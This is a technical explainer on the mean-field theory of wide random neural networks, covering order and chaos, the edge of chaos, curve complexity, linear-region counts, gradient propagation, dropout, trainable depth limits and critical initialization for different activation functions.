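In the ordered phase, different inputs end up with nearly identical outputs. After a hundred layers of the ordered erf network, the pair that started at a correlation of 0.9 has ε of about 10⁻⁷, and its two outputs typically differ by about 0.05 per cent of their size. In the chaotic phase, related inputs eventually become no more alike than unrelated ones. The correlations of the related and unrelated pairs in the table start 0.9 apart, are 0.22 apart after twenty layers, and both end at 0.415. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) describes the output at infinite depth as a constant function of the input in the ordered phase and a function that is discontinuous everywhere in the chaotic phase.

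With either failure, a very deep network treated as a Gaussian process makes the same prediction for every new input, whatever the training data contain. As Bahri and colleagues explain, such a model predicts the target of a new input from that input's covariances with the training inputs. At great depth, all of these covariances equal q*c* in either phase.

On the edge of chaos, correlations still drift towards 1, but more slowly than any exponential. After a hundred layers, the pair that started at 0.9 has a correlation of about 0.96, so the network still distinguishes the two inputs.

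## Do random deep networks compute complex functions?

A curve is a continuous family of inputs, so the recursion for pairs of inputs also determines what a random network does to a curve. Poole and colleagues used this to measure the complexity of the functions that random networks compute. They fed in a circle and calculated how long and twisted it became in each layer. In the chaotic phase, where χ1 is above 1, the curve's complexity grows exponentially with depth, but on the edge of chaos it grows much more slowly.

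### Stretching and bending a circle

The circle consists of the first-layer pre-activations

z(θ) = √(Nq*) (u cos θ + v sin θ),

where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and θ runs from 0 to 2π. Every point on the circle has signal size q*, so in a wide network only the shape of the curve changes from layer to layer.

Dividing the curve's length by √N makes it comparable across widths, and on this scale the circle starts with length 2π√q*. The curvature κ at a point is one over the radius of the circle that fits the curve most closely there, so the circle's curvature starts at 1/√q*. Curvature times length gives the total turning, which is how far the direction of travel rotates along the whole curve. For a circle this is 2π. Enlarging a curve tenfold divides its curvature by ten and leaves its total turning unchanged. A linear network can only map the circle to an ellipse, whose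 total turning is also 2π, so any extra turning comes from the activation function.

Each layer multiplies the squared length of the curve by χ1, as it does any small squared distance. The rule for curvature requires one more term of the correlation recursion. Suppose that two points separated by a small angle θ have decorrelation

ε = aθ²/2 − bθ⁴/24.

The circle has a = b = 1. The coefficient a measures how fast the curve moves as θ changes and b measures its acceleration, and the squared curvature is b/(q*a²). To second order, the next layer changes ε into χ1ε − χ2q*ε²/2, where

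χ2 = σ_w² E[φ″(√q* ζ)²].

Substituting the expansion of ε and collecting the θ² and θ⁴ terms gives the curvature recursion that Poole and colleagues derive:

κ²_next = 3χ2/χ1² + κ²/χ1.

The first term is the new curvature that the activation function's nonlinearity adds at each layer. The second is the curvature from the previous layer, reduced by stretching. In the chaotic phase the two effects balance, and κ² settles at 3χ2/(χ1(χ1 − 1)). The curve's length keeps growing exponentially while its curvature stays constant, so its total turning also grows exponentially.

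Combining the two rules shows that each layer increases the squared turning by 3χ2/χ1 times the squared length. In the ordered phase the length shrinks exponentially, so these additions soon become negligible and the turning levels off.

Poole and colleagues simulated tanh networks of width 1,000 and found that the curves' lengths and curvatures closely matched the predictions. In two-dimensional pictures of these curves, the bends seem to get tighter with depth. Poole and colleagues attribute this appearance to projecting a high-dimensional curve onto a plane. The actual radius of curvature stays constant while the number of turns increases.

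### The erf network at the edge of chaos

For erf, the average of φ″² has a closed form, which gives

χ2 = (16σ_w²/π) q*/(1 + 4q*)^(3/2).

At σ_w² = π√3/4 and q* = 1/2, χ2 is 2/3. Since χ1 is 1 there, the squared curvature rises by 3χ2 = 2 per layer. It starts at 1/q* = 2 in layer 1, so it is 2ℓ in layer ℓ. The curve's length stays at 2π/√2, and multiplying it by the curvature √(2ℓ) gives a total turning of 2π√ℓ in layer ℓ.

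The table compares this network with the ordered one (σ_w² = 1) and the chaotic one (σ_w² = 2) from the previous section. Lengths are relative to that of the starting circle, and one turn is 2π.

| Layers passed | Ordered: length | Ordered: turns | Edge: length | Edge: turns | Chaotic: length | Chaotic: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
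| 20 | 0.26 | 2.1 | 1 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 2.1 | 1 | 10 | 1,500 | 5,700 |

On the edge of chaos, a network needs four times as many layers to double the turning. A critical network still bends its inputs, but the exponential complexity that Poole and colleagues describe occurs in the chaotic phase, which the principle of criticality avoids.

### Could a shallow network do the same?

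Poole and colleagues also proved a limit on networks with a single hidden layer. Take an activation function that never decreases and whose values span a range R, such as tanh with R = 2. Take a curve of inputs whose velocity, projected onto any fixed direction, changes sign at most s times. Then the curve of hidden activations has a length of at most

N(1 + s)R,

whatever the weights and biases. The proof takes a few lines. The length of the curve is at most the sum of the distances that the individual neurons cover. Each neuron's activation moves in one direction until the velocity of its input changes sign, and on each such stretch it can cover at most R.

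An anonymous reviewer of Poole and colleagues found a counterexample to the theorem in the submitted version. Each coordinate of the curve (−2t, 2t + sin t) moves steadily in one direction, so the reviewer counted no sign changes. But a neuron that adds the two coordinates receives sin t, which oscillates for as long as the curve continues. Poole and colleagues fixed this in the published theorem by counting sign changes in every projection, including this sum, and the reviewer accepted the correction.

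As θ goes once around a circle, each tanh neuron rises once and falls once, so the length on the per-neuron scale is at most 4√N. (The paper prints 2√N, half of what its theorem gives.) Length can therefore grow only as the square root of the width, while in the chaotic phase it grows exponentially with depth.

This difference can take many layers to matter. The chaotic erf network stretches the circle's activations to a length of about 7,000 after a hundred layers, and a single hidden layer would need at least three million neurons to match that. After twenty layers the length is only about 20, and the bound rules out only layers with fewer than about 25 neurons. The theorem also limits the length of the hidden activations, not how accurately a shallow network can approximate a function. The paper's abstract therefore goes further than the theorem when it describes a proof that no shallow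 network can efficiently compute these random functions.

In an experiment that comes closer to testing approximation, Poole and colleagues sent the circle through random networks and used linear regression to fit sine and cosine waves of various frequencies to the outputs. Deep chaotic networks could reproduce the high frequencies, but networks with one hidden layer could not, even with 10,000 neurons. The shallow networks were random too, so the experiment shows how little random width contributes, but not what a trained shallow network could do.

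In another experiment, Poole and colleagues studied a linear classifier on the last layer, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. In the input space, this boundary is a curved surface. They used gradient-based optimization to find inputs on the surface and calculated its principal curvatures, which measure how sharply it bends in different directions. The four largest and the four smallest (most negative) all grew exponentially in magnitude with the number of layers between the boundary and the input. Poole and colleagues interpret this as disentangling, because the network maps a highly curved boundary to a flat one. The evidence is numerical and comes from random networks, whose boundaries do not separate any meaningful classes.

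### Counting linear pieces

Curvature is of little use for measuring the complexity of ReLU networks, because they compute functions made of flat pieces joined at kinks, with zero curvature inside each piece. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) therefore count the pieces. They study networks with ReLU or hard tanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and replaces larger numbers with 1 and smaller ones with −1. For a given input, each neuron is on one linear piece of its activation function, and the list of these pieces for all neurons is called the activation pattern. In any region of inputs where the pattern stays the same, the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

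To bound the number of patterns, consider the first layer. Each ReLU neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary in the space of inputs. With m input dimensions, k such boundaries create at most

C(k,0) + C(k,1) + ... + C(k,m)

regions, where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of k. For large k this grows like k^m. Inside each region, the second layer's neurons again have flat boundaries, which cut the region into at most the same number of parts. After n layers, the number of patterns is at most of order k^(mn), or (2k)^(mn) for hard tanh, whose neurons have two boundaries each. For two inputs and three layers of four ReLU neurons, one layer can create 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions, so the whole network has at most 11³ = 1,331.

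This upper bound is exponential in depth and holds for every choice of weights. It is tight to leading order, because networks that Guido Montúfar and colleagues built by hand in 2014 reach it. But random weights may produce far fewer patterns.

Raghu and colleagues measured trajectory length in random networks, which is the length of a curve of inputs after it passes through a given number of layers. They proved lower bounds on its expected growth. For wide hard-tanh networks without bias, the growth factor per layer is proportional to √σ_w. Mean-field theory gives the same scaling when the weights are large. The fraction of neurons on the sloping part of hard tanh is then proportional to 1/σ_w, so χ1 is proportional to σ_w, and length grows by a factor of √χ1 per layer.

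They also linked length to the number of transitions, in which a neuron switches from one linear piece to another as the input moves along the curve. With very large weights, almost every hard-tanh neuron is at −1 or 1. A neuron flips in response to one neuron below it if the weight between them is larger in magnitude than the sum of its other inputs. This happens with probability of order 1/√k, where k is the number of neurons below. Each neuron therefore responds to about √k of them, so the number of transitions grows by a factor of about √k per layer. The lower bound on length grows by the same factor in this limit. In simulations, the number of transitions was also proportional to length at more moderate weights.

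### The missing factor of two

For ReLU, the theorem of Raghu and colleagues states that expected trajectory length in layer d is at least

O(σ_w√k/√(k+1))^d

times the original length. The notation O(...) hides a constant factor, which is usually harmless. Here, however, the constant is inside the power, so it compounds with depth. In the proof it is 1/2, which makes the growth factor about σ_w/2 in wide layers. The bound therefore guarantees exponential growth only when σ_w² is greater than 4.

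At the standard ReLU setting, σ_w² = 2, the correct factor is 0.71. After fifty layers the bound guarantees only that the length is at least 3 × 10⁻⁸ times the original. Without the 1/2, the factor would be 1.41, and the bound would guarantee that the length grows by a factor of at least 3 × 10⁷. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, identified the missing 2, which they call a critical typo, and confirmed it with the theorem's authors. By then a 2019 paper on sparse networks had repeated the error.

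Mean-field theory gives the actual growth rate. The slope of ReLU is 1 for half of the neurons and 0 for the rest, so E[φ′²] = 1/2 and χ1 = σ_w²/2. The squared length therefore grows exponentially with depth when σ_w² is above 2 and stays constant when σ_w² equals 2.

Hanin and colleagues proved a more precise result for σ_w² = 2 that holds at finite width. For n_0 inputs, n_L outputs and hidden layers of widths n_ℓ, the expected ratio of output length to input length is approximately

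C √(n_L/n_0) exp(−(5/8) Σ 1/n_ℓ),

where C is a constant slightly below 1 that depends only on the number of outputs. With a hundred hidden layers, the exponential is 0.94 at width 1,000 and 0.54 at width 100, so the expected length shrinks slightly with depth. The shrinkage comes from random fluctuations. A layer of width n multiplies the squared length of a small segment by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The average of the square root of such a factor is about 1 − 5/(8n), slightly less than 1.

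The variance of the length ratio is at most n_L/n_0 regardless of depth, so few networks have lengths far above the average. Hanin and colleagues checked the formula on a line segment with 500 random initializations of each architecture. The measured averages closely matched the theory and were far above the older lower bound.

The largest possible number of linear pieces also differs from the typical number. Hanin and colleagues cite two earlier papers by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* and *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, as parallel results. Some functions easy to build by hand, including some with exponentially many pieces, are vanishingly unlikely to arise from random weights.

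This is consistent with the exponential growth that Poole and colleagues found, because they found it where χ1 is above 1. Multiplying all the weights and biases of a ReLU network by c multiplies its output, and the length of any output curve, by c^L. Large enough weights will therefore always produce length that grows exponentially with depth, even though this rescaling adds no bends to the function.

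### What a random network computes and what a trained one learns

Another reviewer of Poole and colleagues' paper doubted that the chaotic phase was relevant to applications, since a noisy or deformed image of a cat still shows a cat. The reviewer asked why anyone would want to compute chaotic functions in practice. Poole and colleagues propose a more modest use for their theory, as a null model to compare with trained networks.

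Training can also create complexity that was absent at initialization. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional ReLU network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, starting from σ_w² = 2. Trajectory length did not grow exponentially with depth at initialization, which surprised them but is expected when χ1 = 1. During training the weights grew, and trajectory length began to increase exponentially with depth. The length theorem of Hanin and colleagues covers only random initialization, so it doesn't conflict with this observation.

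Raghu and colleagues argue that a disturbance in one layer grows exponentially through later layers, so the early layers are the most sensitive. They tested this by adding noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Noise of magnitude 0.25 reduced accuracy by 70 percentage points when added to the first layer, but by only about 2 points when added to the fifth.

They also trained a single layer of a fully connected network on handwritten digits and left the others at their random values. Accuracy was higher when the trained layer was earlier in the network. Exponential growth is a poor explanation for this, because the network used hard tanh with σ_w² = 1. For hard tanh, χ1 is σ_w² times the fraction of neurons between −1 and 1, so it was below 1 and small random disturbances would have shrunk on the way to the output. A more likely reason is that an earlier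 layer has more nonlinear layers after it to process its output.

The paper also tests whether limiting trajectory length improves accuracy. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over a batch of examples, reduced trajectory length in a CIFAR-10 network. Trajectory regularization, which instead adds a penalty proportional to the ratio of a curve's current length to its original length, matched the accuracy of batch normalization. Both did considerably better than a network with neither. However, the trajectory regularization layers also multiplied their outputs by a learned factor, so the improvement may have come from this rescaling rather than from the penalty.

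## How deep can a network be and still train?

Away from the edge of chaos, the correlation between two inputs eventually settles at a value that carries almost no information about them. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated how many layers this takes. They proposed that gradient descent can't train a network much deeper than that, and tested this on networks of up to 300 layers.

### The depth scale of correlations

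Suppose that the correlation of two inputs differs from its fixed point c* by a small amount. One layer multiplies this deviation by the slope of the correlation curve at c*, which is

χ_c = σ_w² E[φ′(u_a) φ′(u_b)],

where u_a and u_b are Gaussians of variance q* and correlation c*. After ℓ layers the deviation is χ_c^ℓ times its original value, or e^(−ℓ/ξ_c), with

ξ_c = −1/ln χ_c.

The depth scale ξ_c is the number of layers over which the deviation falls by a factor of e. In the ordered phase c* is 1, so χ_c equals χ1 and ξ_c is −1/ln χ1. In the erf network with σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.0466, χ1 is 0.874 and ξ_c is about 7.4 layers.

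As the variances approach the edge of chaos from either side, the slope at c* approaches 1 and ξ_c grows without limit. On the edge itself, the correlation converges to c* more slowly than exponentially. In the critical erf network, each layer reduces a small decorrelation ε by about ε²/6, so 1/ε grows by about 1/6 per layer and ε is approximately 6/ℓ at large depth ℓ.

Schoenholz and colleagues checked this formula the same way they checked the one for ξ_q. The fitted values agreed well with the formula and rose sharply at the edge.

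### Gradients on the way back

Backpropagation computes the backward signal δ_i^(ℓ) by multiplying φ′(z_i^(ℓ)) by the sum of the terms W_ji^(ℓ+1) δ_j^(ℓ+1) from the next layer. Square this product and average over the random weights. The cross terms in the sum vanish, as they did in the forward calculation, and N terms remain, each with a weight variance of σ_w²/N. If the three factors are independent of one another, the result is

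mean of δ² in layer ℓ = σ_w² E[φ′²] × mean of δ² in layer ℓ+1.

Each step back through a layer multiplies the mean square of δ by χ1, the same number that determines how small differences between inputs grow or shrink on the forward pass. If the layer widths differ, there is an extra factor of N_(ℓ+1)/N_ℓ. A weight's gradient is δ times an activation whose mean square soon settles, so the squared gradients of the weights also change by a factor of χ1 per layer.

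Gradients vanish in the ordered phase, explode in the chaotic phase and keep their size on the edge between the two. This matches how changes propagate forward through the network. Changing a weight in an early layer changes the pre-activations there. Later layers shrink that change in the ordered phase, until the output barely moves, and amplify it in the chaotic phase.

For the erf network with σ_b² = 0.0466, the numbers are:

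| σ_w² | χ1 | ξ_c (layers) | Factor on the mean of δ² over 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.874 | 7.4 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 | 0.950 | 20 | 0.006 |
| 1.3 | 0.982 | 55 | 0.16 |
| 1.360 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 2 | 1.157 | 10 | 2.2 × 10⁶ |

Training also needs the gradients of similar examples to agree. Otherwise, an update that helps with one example does not help with similar ones. The same calculation with two inputs shows that each layer multiplies the covariance of their backward signals by χ_c, so the agreement between gradients also decays with the depth scale ξ_c.

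Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, using MNIST images of handwritten digits and values of σ_w² from 1 to 4. The squared gradients changed exponentially from layer to layer over many orders of magnitude. The measured rates agreed well with −ln χ1 except near the edge, where they differed mainly because the networks had finite width.

### The assumption of independent weights

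The gradient calculation treats δ_j^(ℓ+1) as independent of the weight W_ji^(ℓ+1) that multiplies it. This is not strictly true, because δ^(ℓ+1) depends on the pre-activations of layer ℓ+1, which that weight helps determine. Schoenholz and colleagues therefore assumed that the backward pass uses weights drawn independently of the forward ones. Later papers call this the gradient independence assumption.

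For fully connected networks of infinite width, *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) proves that the assumption gives the correct result. The proof requires the backward signal at the output to be random with mean zero, and the derivatives of the activation function to grow no faster than a polynomial. It does not cover batch normalization, whose gradient has singularities. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) gives another proof, which shows why reusing the weights has so little effect. The part of the backward signal that could depend on the forward pass is proportional to the average diagonal entry of the weight matrix, and this average goes to zero as the width grows.

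The gradient recursion is therefore about as secure as the forward ones. It describes very wide networks before training.

### The training experiments

Schoenholz and colleagues then hypothesized that a random network is trainable only if information about the inputs can travel forward through it and information about the gradients can travel back. By their analysis, both can happen only if the depth L is not much larger than ξ_c.

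To test this, Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They kept σ_b² at 0.05 and varied σ_w² from 1 to 4, crossing the edge of chaos at about 1.76. The training methods were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, and RMSProp, which also divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. They chose the learning rate, the multiple of the gradient that each step subtracts, by grid search. For SGD it was 10⁻³ up to about 200 layers and 10⁻⁴ beyond that, and for RMSProp it was 10⁻⁵.

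"Deep Information Propagation" plotted training accuracy against depth and weight variance. The deepest trainable networks were near the edge of chaos, and only shallow networks trained far from it on either side. The maximum trainable depth was roughly L = 6ξ_c. This limit showed no obvious dependence on the dataset, the training method or the length of training, which ranged from 200 to 14,000 steps. The paper concluded that the bound is universal, and that deeper networks need initial variances closer to criticality.

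For the erf network, the rule gives a limit of about 44 layers at σ_w² = 1, about 117 at 1.2 and about 330 at 1.3. On the chaotic side, at σ_w² = 2, the limit is about 61. At a depth of 6ξ_c, a deviation from c* has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400.

The experiments measured how well the networks fitted their training data. Successful runs reached 100 per cent training accuracy, and test accuracy was 98 per cent for MNIST and 55 per cent for CIFAR-10. Schoenholz and colleagues stress that they were studying trainability and did not try to optimize test accuracy.

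### Why six?

No one has derived the number 6. Schoenholz and colleagues write that "it would be interesting to understand why" the limit falls there. *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues, 2019) calls the factor ad hoc and unexplained.

*Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reran the experiments at depths of 10 to 250 layers and found that the limit of 6ξ_c was too low. The measured limit was closer to 12|1/ln χ1|, where |1/ln χ1| is the depth scale of the gradients. In the ordered phase this doubles the old limit, because the two depth scales are equal there. In the chaotic phase the gradient scale is shorter than ξ_c. For the erf network at σ_w² = 2, it is 6.8 layers and ξ_c is 10. The new rule therefore gives a limit of about 82 layers, while 12ξ_c would give about 122.

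The factor of 6 in 6ξ_c probably depends on how long one trains. Huang and colleagues point out that 6ξ_c was already too low in two of the original experiments, the longer runs of 2,000 and 14,000 steps. Most of their own runs lasted between 1,000 and 3,000 steps. If the training time a network needs grows exponentially with L/ξ_c, then training for e times as many steps increases the maximum trainable depth by about ξ_c layers. The limit would then grow so slowly that it would look almost fixed in any one set of experiments.

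### How dropout caps the depth

Dropout is a method of reducing overfitting. At each training step, it keeps each activation with probability p (the keep rate) and sets the rest to zero. It divides the kept activations by p so that each activation's average stays the same.

The averages of squares and products do change. An activation that survives with probability p and grows by a factor of 1/p has its mean square multiplied by p/p² = 1/p. For a single input, dropout therefore acts like an increase in the weight variance:

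q_(ℓ+1) = (σ_w²/p) E[φ²] + σ_b².

For two inputs with independent masks, both copies of a neuron survive with probability p², and the product of their activations is scaled by 1/p². These factors cancel, so the covariance recursion is the same as without dropout.

Now send the same input through the network twice, with different masks. The correlation starts at 1. In the next layer the covariance is σ_w² E[φ²] + σ_b², but the signal size is (σ_w²/p) E[φ²] + σ_b², which is larger. The correlation is therefore 1 − h, with

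h = ((1 − p)/p) σ_w² E[φ²]/q*.

Since h is positive for any keep rate below 1, c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. Dropout removes different neurons in the two passes, and scaling up the remaining ones doesn't make the signals match again. If both passes used the same mask, identical signals would stay identical and c = 1 would still be a fixed point.

With dropout, correlations settle at some c* below 1 at every weight variance. The sharp transition between order and chaos disappears, and ξ_c is finite everywhere. In the critical erf network, dropping one activation in a hundred raises the signal size from 0.5 to 0.509 and gives an h of about 0.009. This small disturbance recurs in every layer, and the correlation of two identical inputs drifts from 1 down to about 0.77. The slope of the correlation curve there is 0.93, which gives a ξ_c of about 14 layers. The network had no depth limit without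 dropout, but now has a limit of 6ξ_c ≈ 85 layers.

Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with keep rates of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94. Even at 0.99, the maximum trainable depth was about 100 layers.

These experiments also help separate two explanations for the depth limit. Without dropout, correlations and gradients decay at the same rate throughout the ordered phase, so either could stop training. With dropout, one can still choose variances that preserve the size of the gradients, but correlations decay regardless. Schoenholz and colleagues found that ξ_c still predicted the trainable region, which suggests that stable gradients alone are not enough. Huang and colleagues found that both scales matter. In their dropout experiments, the limit was 12ξ_c at small weight variances and 12 times the gradient scale at large ones.

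Huang and colleagues also question the gradient independence assumption in networks with dropout. Under this assumption, the covariance of two inputs' gradients should shrink faster than their mean square, but in simulations of 200-layer networks both changed by a factor of χ1 per layer. These measurements are inconclusive because they used absolute values. The product of two unrelated gradients is about as large in absolute value as the product of two aligned ones, so this measure would still change by a factor of χ1 per layer even if the gradients had become unrelated.

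### Smooth and kinked activation functions

Fernandez Sarmiento (2026), in *Dropout Universality*, calculated how fast ξ_c shrinks as dropout increases, and found that the answer depends on whether the activation function has a kink. Let m = 1 − c* be the decorrelation at the new fixed point. In a network that would be on the edge of chaos without dropout, each layer adds h to the decorrelation, and the curvature of the correlation map removes some of it. For a smooth function such as tanh or erf, the amount removed is proportional to m², so the two balance when m is proportional to h^(1/2). The slope at the fixed point falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to m, and therefore

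ξ_c ∝ h^(−1/2).

With ReLU, two nearly identical signals can fall on opposite sides of zero, so that one passes and the other becomes zero. The fraction of neurons where this happens is proportional to √m, and the squared difference at each of them is proportional to m. The map therefore removes an amount proportional to m^(3/2), and the same argument gives

ξ_c ∝ h^(−1/3).

Making dropout a hundred times weaker lengthens ξ_c about tenfold for a smooth function, but less than fivefold for a kinked one.

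The calculation also implies that, for a fixed total amount of dropout, spreading it evenly over the layers gives the shortest effective ξ_c. For smooth functions, using twice the rate in half of the layers lengthens this scale by a factor of √2, whichever half is chosen. Fernandez Sarmiento prefers dropout in the layers nearest the input because an early mask disturbs more of the later layers.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a six-layer network had 20 per cent dropout in three consecutive layers and none in the others. Moving the dropout from the first three layers to the last three raised the final test loss from 1.82 to 3.62 and lowered accuracy from 43.1 to 39.5 per cent. This result supports the advice on placement but provides little evidence about maximum depth, because a six-layer network also trains with uniform dropout. Much of the benefit of putting dropout in the first layers came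 late in training. Over 25 random seeds, 30 per cent dropout in the first two layers reduced the final test loss by 23 per cent relative to uniform dropout, but it reduced the lowest loss reached during training by only 2 per cent.

### Does information passing through mean that the network trains?

The depth scales and the gradient recursion follow from the mathematics of wide random networks, but their link to whether a network trains is a hypothesis. Schoenholz and colleagues state this hypothesis in a weaker and a stronger form. In their experimental section, they call the passage of information a necessary condition for training. In their abstract, they write that random networks may be trained "precisely when information can travel through them", which would make it sufficient too.

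Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced part of the hypothesis with a derivation. They used the neural tangent kernel, a table whose entry for two inputs is the dot product of their output gradients with respect to all the parameters. In an infinitely wide network this table stays constant during training, and the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays like e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t the training time. Training becomes unstable if η exceeds about 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, so the slowest part of the error takes time proportional to κ to decay, where κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

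In the ordered phase, the table's entries all approach the same value and κ grows roughly like χ1^(−ℓ)/ℓ, so training time grows exponentially with depth, on the scale ξ_c = −1/ln χ1. This supports the original claim for ordered networks, except that training slows gradually with depth instead of reaching a sharp limit. On the edge of chaos, κ approaches (m + 2)/2 for m training examples, so these networks remain trainable at any depth.

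The result for the chaotic phase contradicts the hypothesis. In this phase κ approaches 1, and a network of any depth can fit its training data. But the network fails to generalize, because its predictions for new inputs shrink towards zero with depth, roughly like ℓ(χ_c/χ1)^ℓ. In the erf network at σ_w² = 2, the ratio χ_c/χ1 is 0.78, giving a depth scale of only about 4 layers.

Xiao and colleagues confirmed this by training convolutional networks with 400 combinations of depth and weight variance on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Far into the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but only around 10 per cent test accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes.

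The chaotic networks of Schoenholz and colleagues may have failed to train because their learning rates were too high. In the chaotic phase the largest eigenvalue grows like χ1^ℓ, so the highest stable learning rate shrinks exponentially with depth. Xiao and colleagues scaled the learning rate to match, while Schoenholz and colleagues used one or two fixed values for all the weight variances they tested.

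The derivation assumes that the network is much wider than it is deep. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) confirms that erf and ReLU networks in the ordered phase quickly become untrainable as depth increases. But it finds that networks in the chaotic phase follow the theory only when their depth is a tiny fraction of their width.

There is also evidence against the stronger claim, that the passage of information is sufficient for training. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* reports that 100-layer tanh networks on the edge of chaos, trained for a fixed time at a typical learning rate of 10⁻³, reach lower accuracy once σ_w² exceeds about 2.5. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025) trained 300-layer tanh networks on MNIST for ten epochs. Networks with almost no bias variance learned, but none did at σ_b² ≈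 0.006. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks with eight times that bias variance, so the learning rate and training time probably contributed to these failures.

The choice of variance matters much less in shallow networks. Pretorius and colleagues trained more than 12,000 ReLU networks with at most 20 layers, on four image datasets and with dropout rates from 0 to 50 per cent. They found no statistically significant difference in training speed or test accuracy over a wide range of weight variances around the critical value, and only extreme values did clearly worse. The experiment isolates the effect of signal size, because changing the weight variance of a bias-free ReLU network rescales the signals without affecting their correlations. They contrast their moderate depths with the networks of up to 10,000 layers that others have trained from critical initializations.

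## How are the variances chosen for each activation function?

The deepest networks train only near criticality, so building one requires knowing which σ_w² and σ_b² are critical for its activation function φ. Roberts and Yaida find these values with a short calculation using Gaussian averages of φ and its derivative. ReLU and tanh each have one critical setting, which has zero bias variance. GELU needs a small bias variance, and the sigmoid has no critical setting.

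### Two conditions and an algorithm

Roberts and Yaida require both susceptibilities to equal 1 at the fixed point:

χ∥ = (σ_w²/q*) E[z φ(z) φ′(z)] = 1 and χ1 = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²] = 1,

where z is Gaussian with variance q*. The fixed point itself must satisfy q* = σ_w² E[φ(z)²] + σ_b². That makes three equations for three unknowns, σ_w², σ_b² and q*.

One could try every pair of variances, find its fixed point and evaluate both susceptibilities there. It is quicker to start from the signal size:

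1. For a candidate size q, calculate the ratio χ∥/χ1 = E[zφφ′]/(q E[φ′²]), in which σ_w² cancels. Vary q until the ratio is 1.
2. Set σ_w² = 1/E[φ′²], which makes χ1 equal to 1.
3. Set σ_b² = q − E[φ²]/E[φ′²], which makes q a fixed point.
4. Check that σ_b² is not negative, since a variance can't be.

In the erf network, the ratio in step 1 is 1/(1 + 2q), which equals 1 only at q = 0. Steps 2 and 3 then give σ_w² = π/4 ≈ 0.785 and σ_b² = 0.

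The outcome of step 1 is often clear from the shape of the activation function, without calculation. Since χ∥ − χ1 = σ_w² E[φφ″], the two susceptibilities are equal when the average of φφ″ is zero. This product is negative where the graph of φ bends towards the horizontal axis and positive where it bends away. The graph of tanh only bends towards the axis, so tanh can't have a critical point at a positive size. A function whose graph bends both ways can have one, because the positive and negative contributions can cancel.

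At finite width, a network's higher-order statistics can also grow exponentially with depth. Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, find that a single condition governs the criticality of all these statistics, so controlling them requires no hyperparameters beyond the two variances.

### A line or a point?

For tanh, the mean-field papers give a line of good settings, the edge of chaos, while the textbook gives the single point σ_w² = 1, σ_b² = 0. The two results are compatible because the textbook adds a condition. The edge of chaos requires only a fixed point and χ1 = 1, which gives two equations in three unknowns and leaves a line of solutions. The textbook also requires χ∥ = 1, which selects a point on that line.

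Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, give a method for finding the line. It starts from a chosen bias variance σ_b², repeatedly replaces q by σ_b² + E[φ²]/E[φ′²] until q stops changing, and then sets σ_w² = 1/E[φ′²]. The update for q is step 3 of the textbook's algorithm solved for q instead of σ_b². They prove that for functions shaped like tanh the line extends to every bias variance.

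For erf, the closed forms give the whole line:

| q* | σ_w² | σ_b² | χ1 | χ∥ | ξ_q (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.785 | 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.05 | 0.860 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.929 | 0.0009 | 1 | 0.83 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.360 | 0.0466 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.356 | 0.609 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.6 |

All five settings are on the edge of chaos, but only the first is a critical point. The erf network used as an example so far is in the fourth row.

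The condition χ1 = 1 protects small differences in direction between two inputs and keeps the gradients from vanishing or exploding. The condition χ∥ = 1 protects differences in size. In the fourth-row network, two inputs with signal sizes of 2 and 0.1 in the first layer have sizes within 6 per cent of each other by the seventh. At the critical point, their sizes still differ by about 5 per cent after a hundred layers. The fourth-row network does keep some of the original difference, because the activation function turns part of it into a difference in direction, which χ1 = 1 preserves.

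The drawback of the second condition is that the signal size falls towards zero at the critical point, whereas in the fourth-row network it settles at a convenient 0.5. A value of χ∥ below 1 does little harm if the fixed point is a reasonable size, but a value above 1 drives the signal size away from the fixed point. Experiments show that very deep networks can train without χ∥ = 1. The deepest tanh networks that Schoenholz and colleagues trained were on the line but well away from the textbook's point.

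Hayou and colleagues searched along the critical line for tanh for the best initialization, training networks on MNIST for 100 epochs. The best σ_b was 0.08 for 30 layers and 0.02 for 200, so deeper networks did better closer to the critical point, where inputs merge more slowly. But 0.02 was the smallest value they tried, so zero might have been better still. They advise against very small values because the signal size then approaches zero.

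### ReLU and other scale-invariant functions

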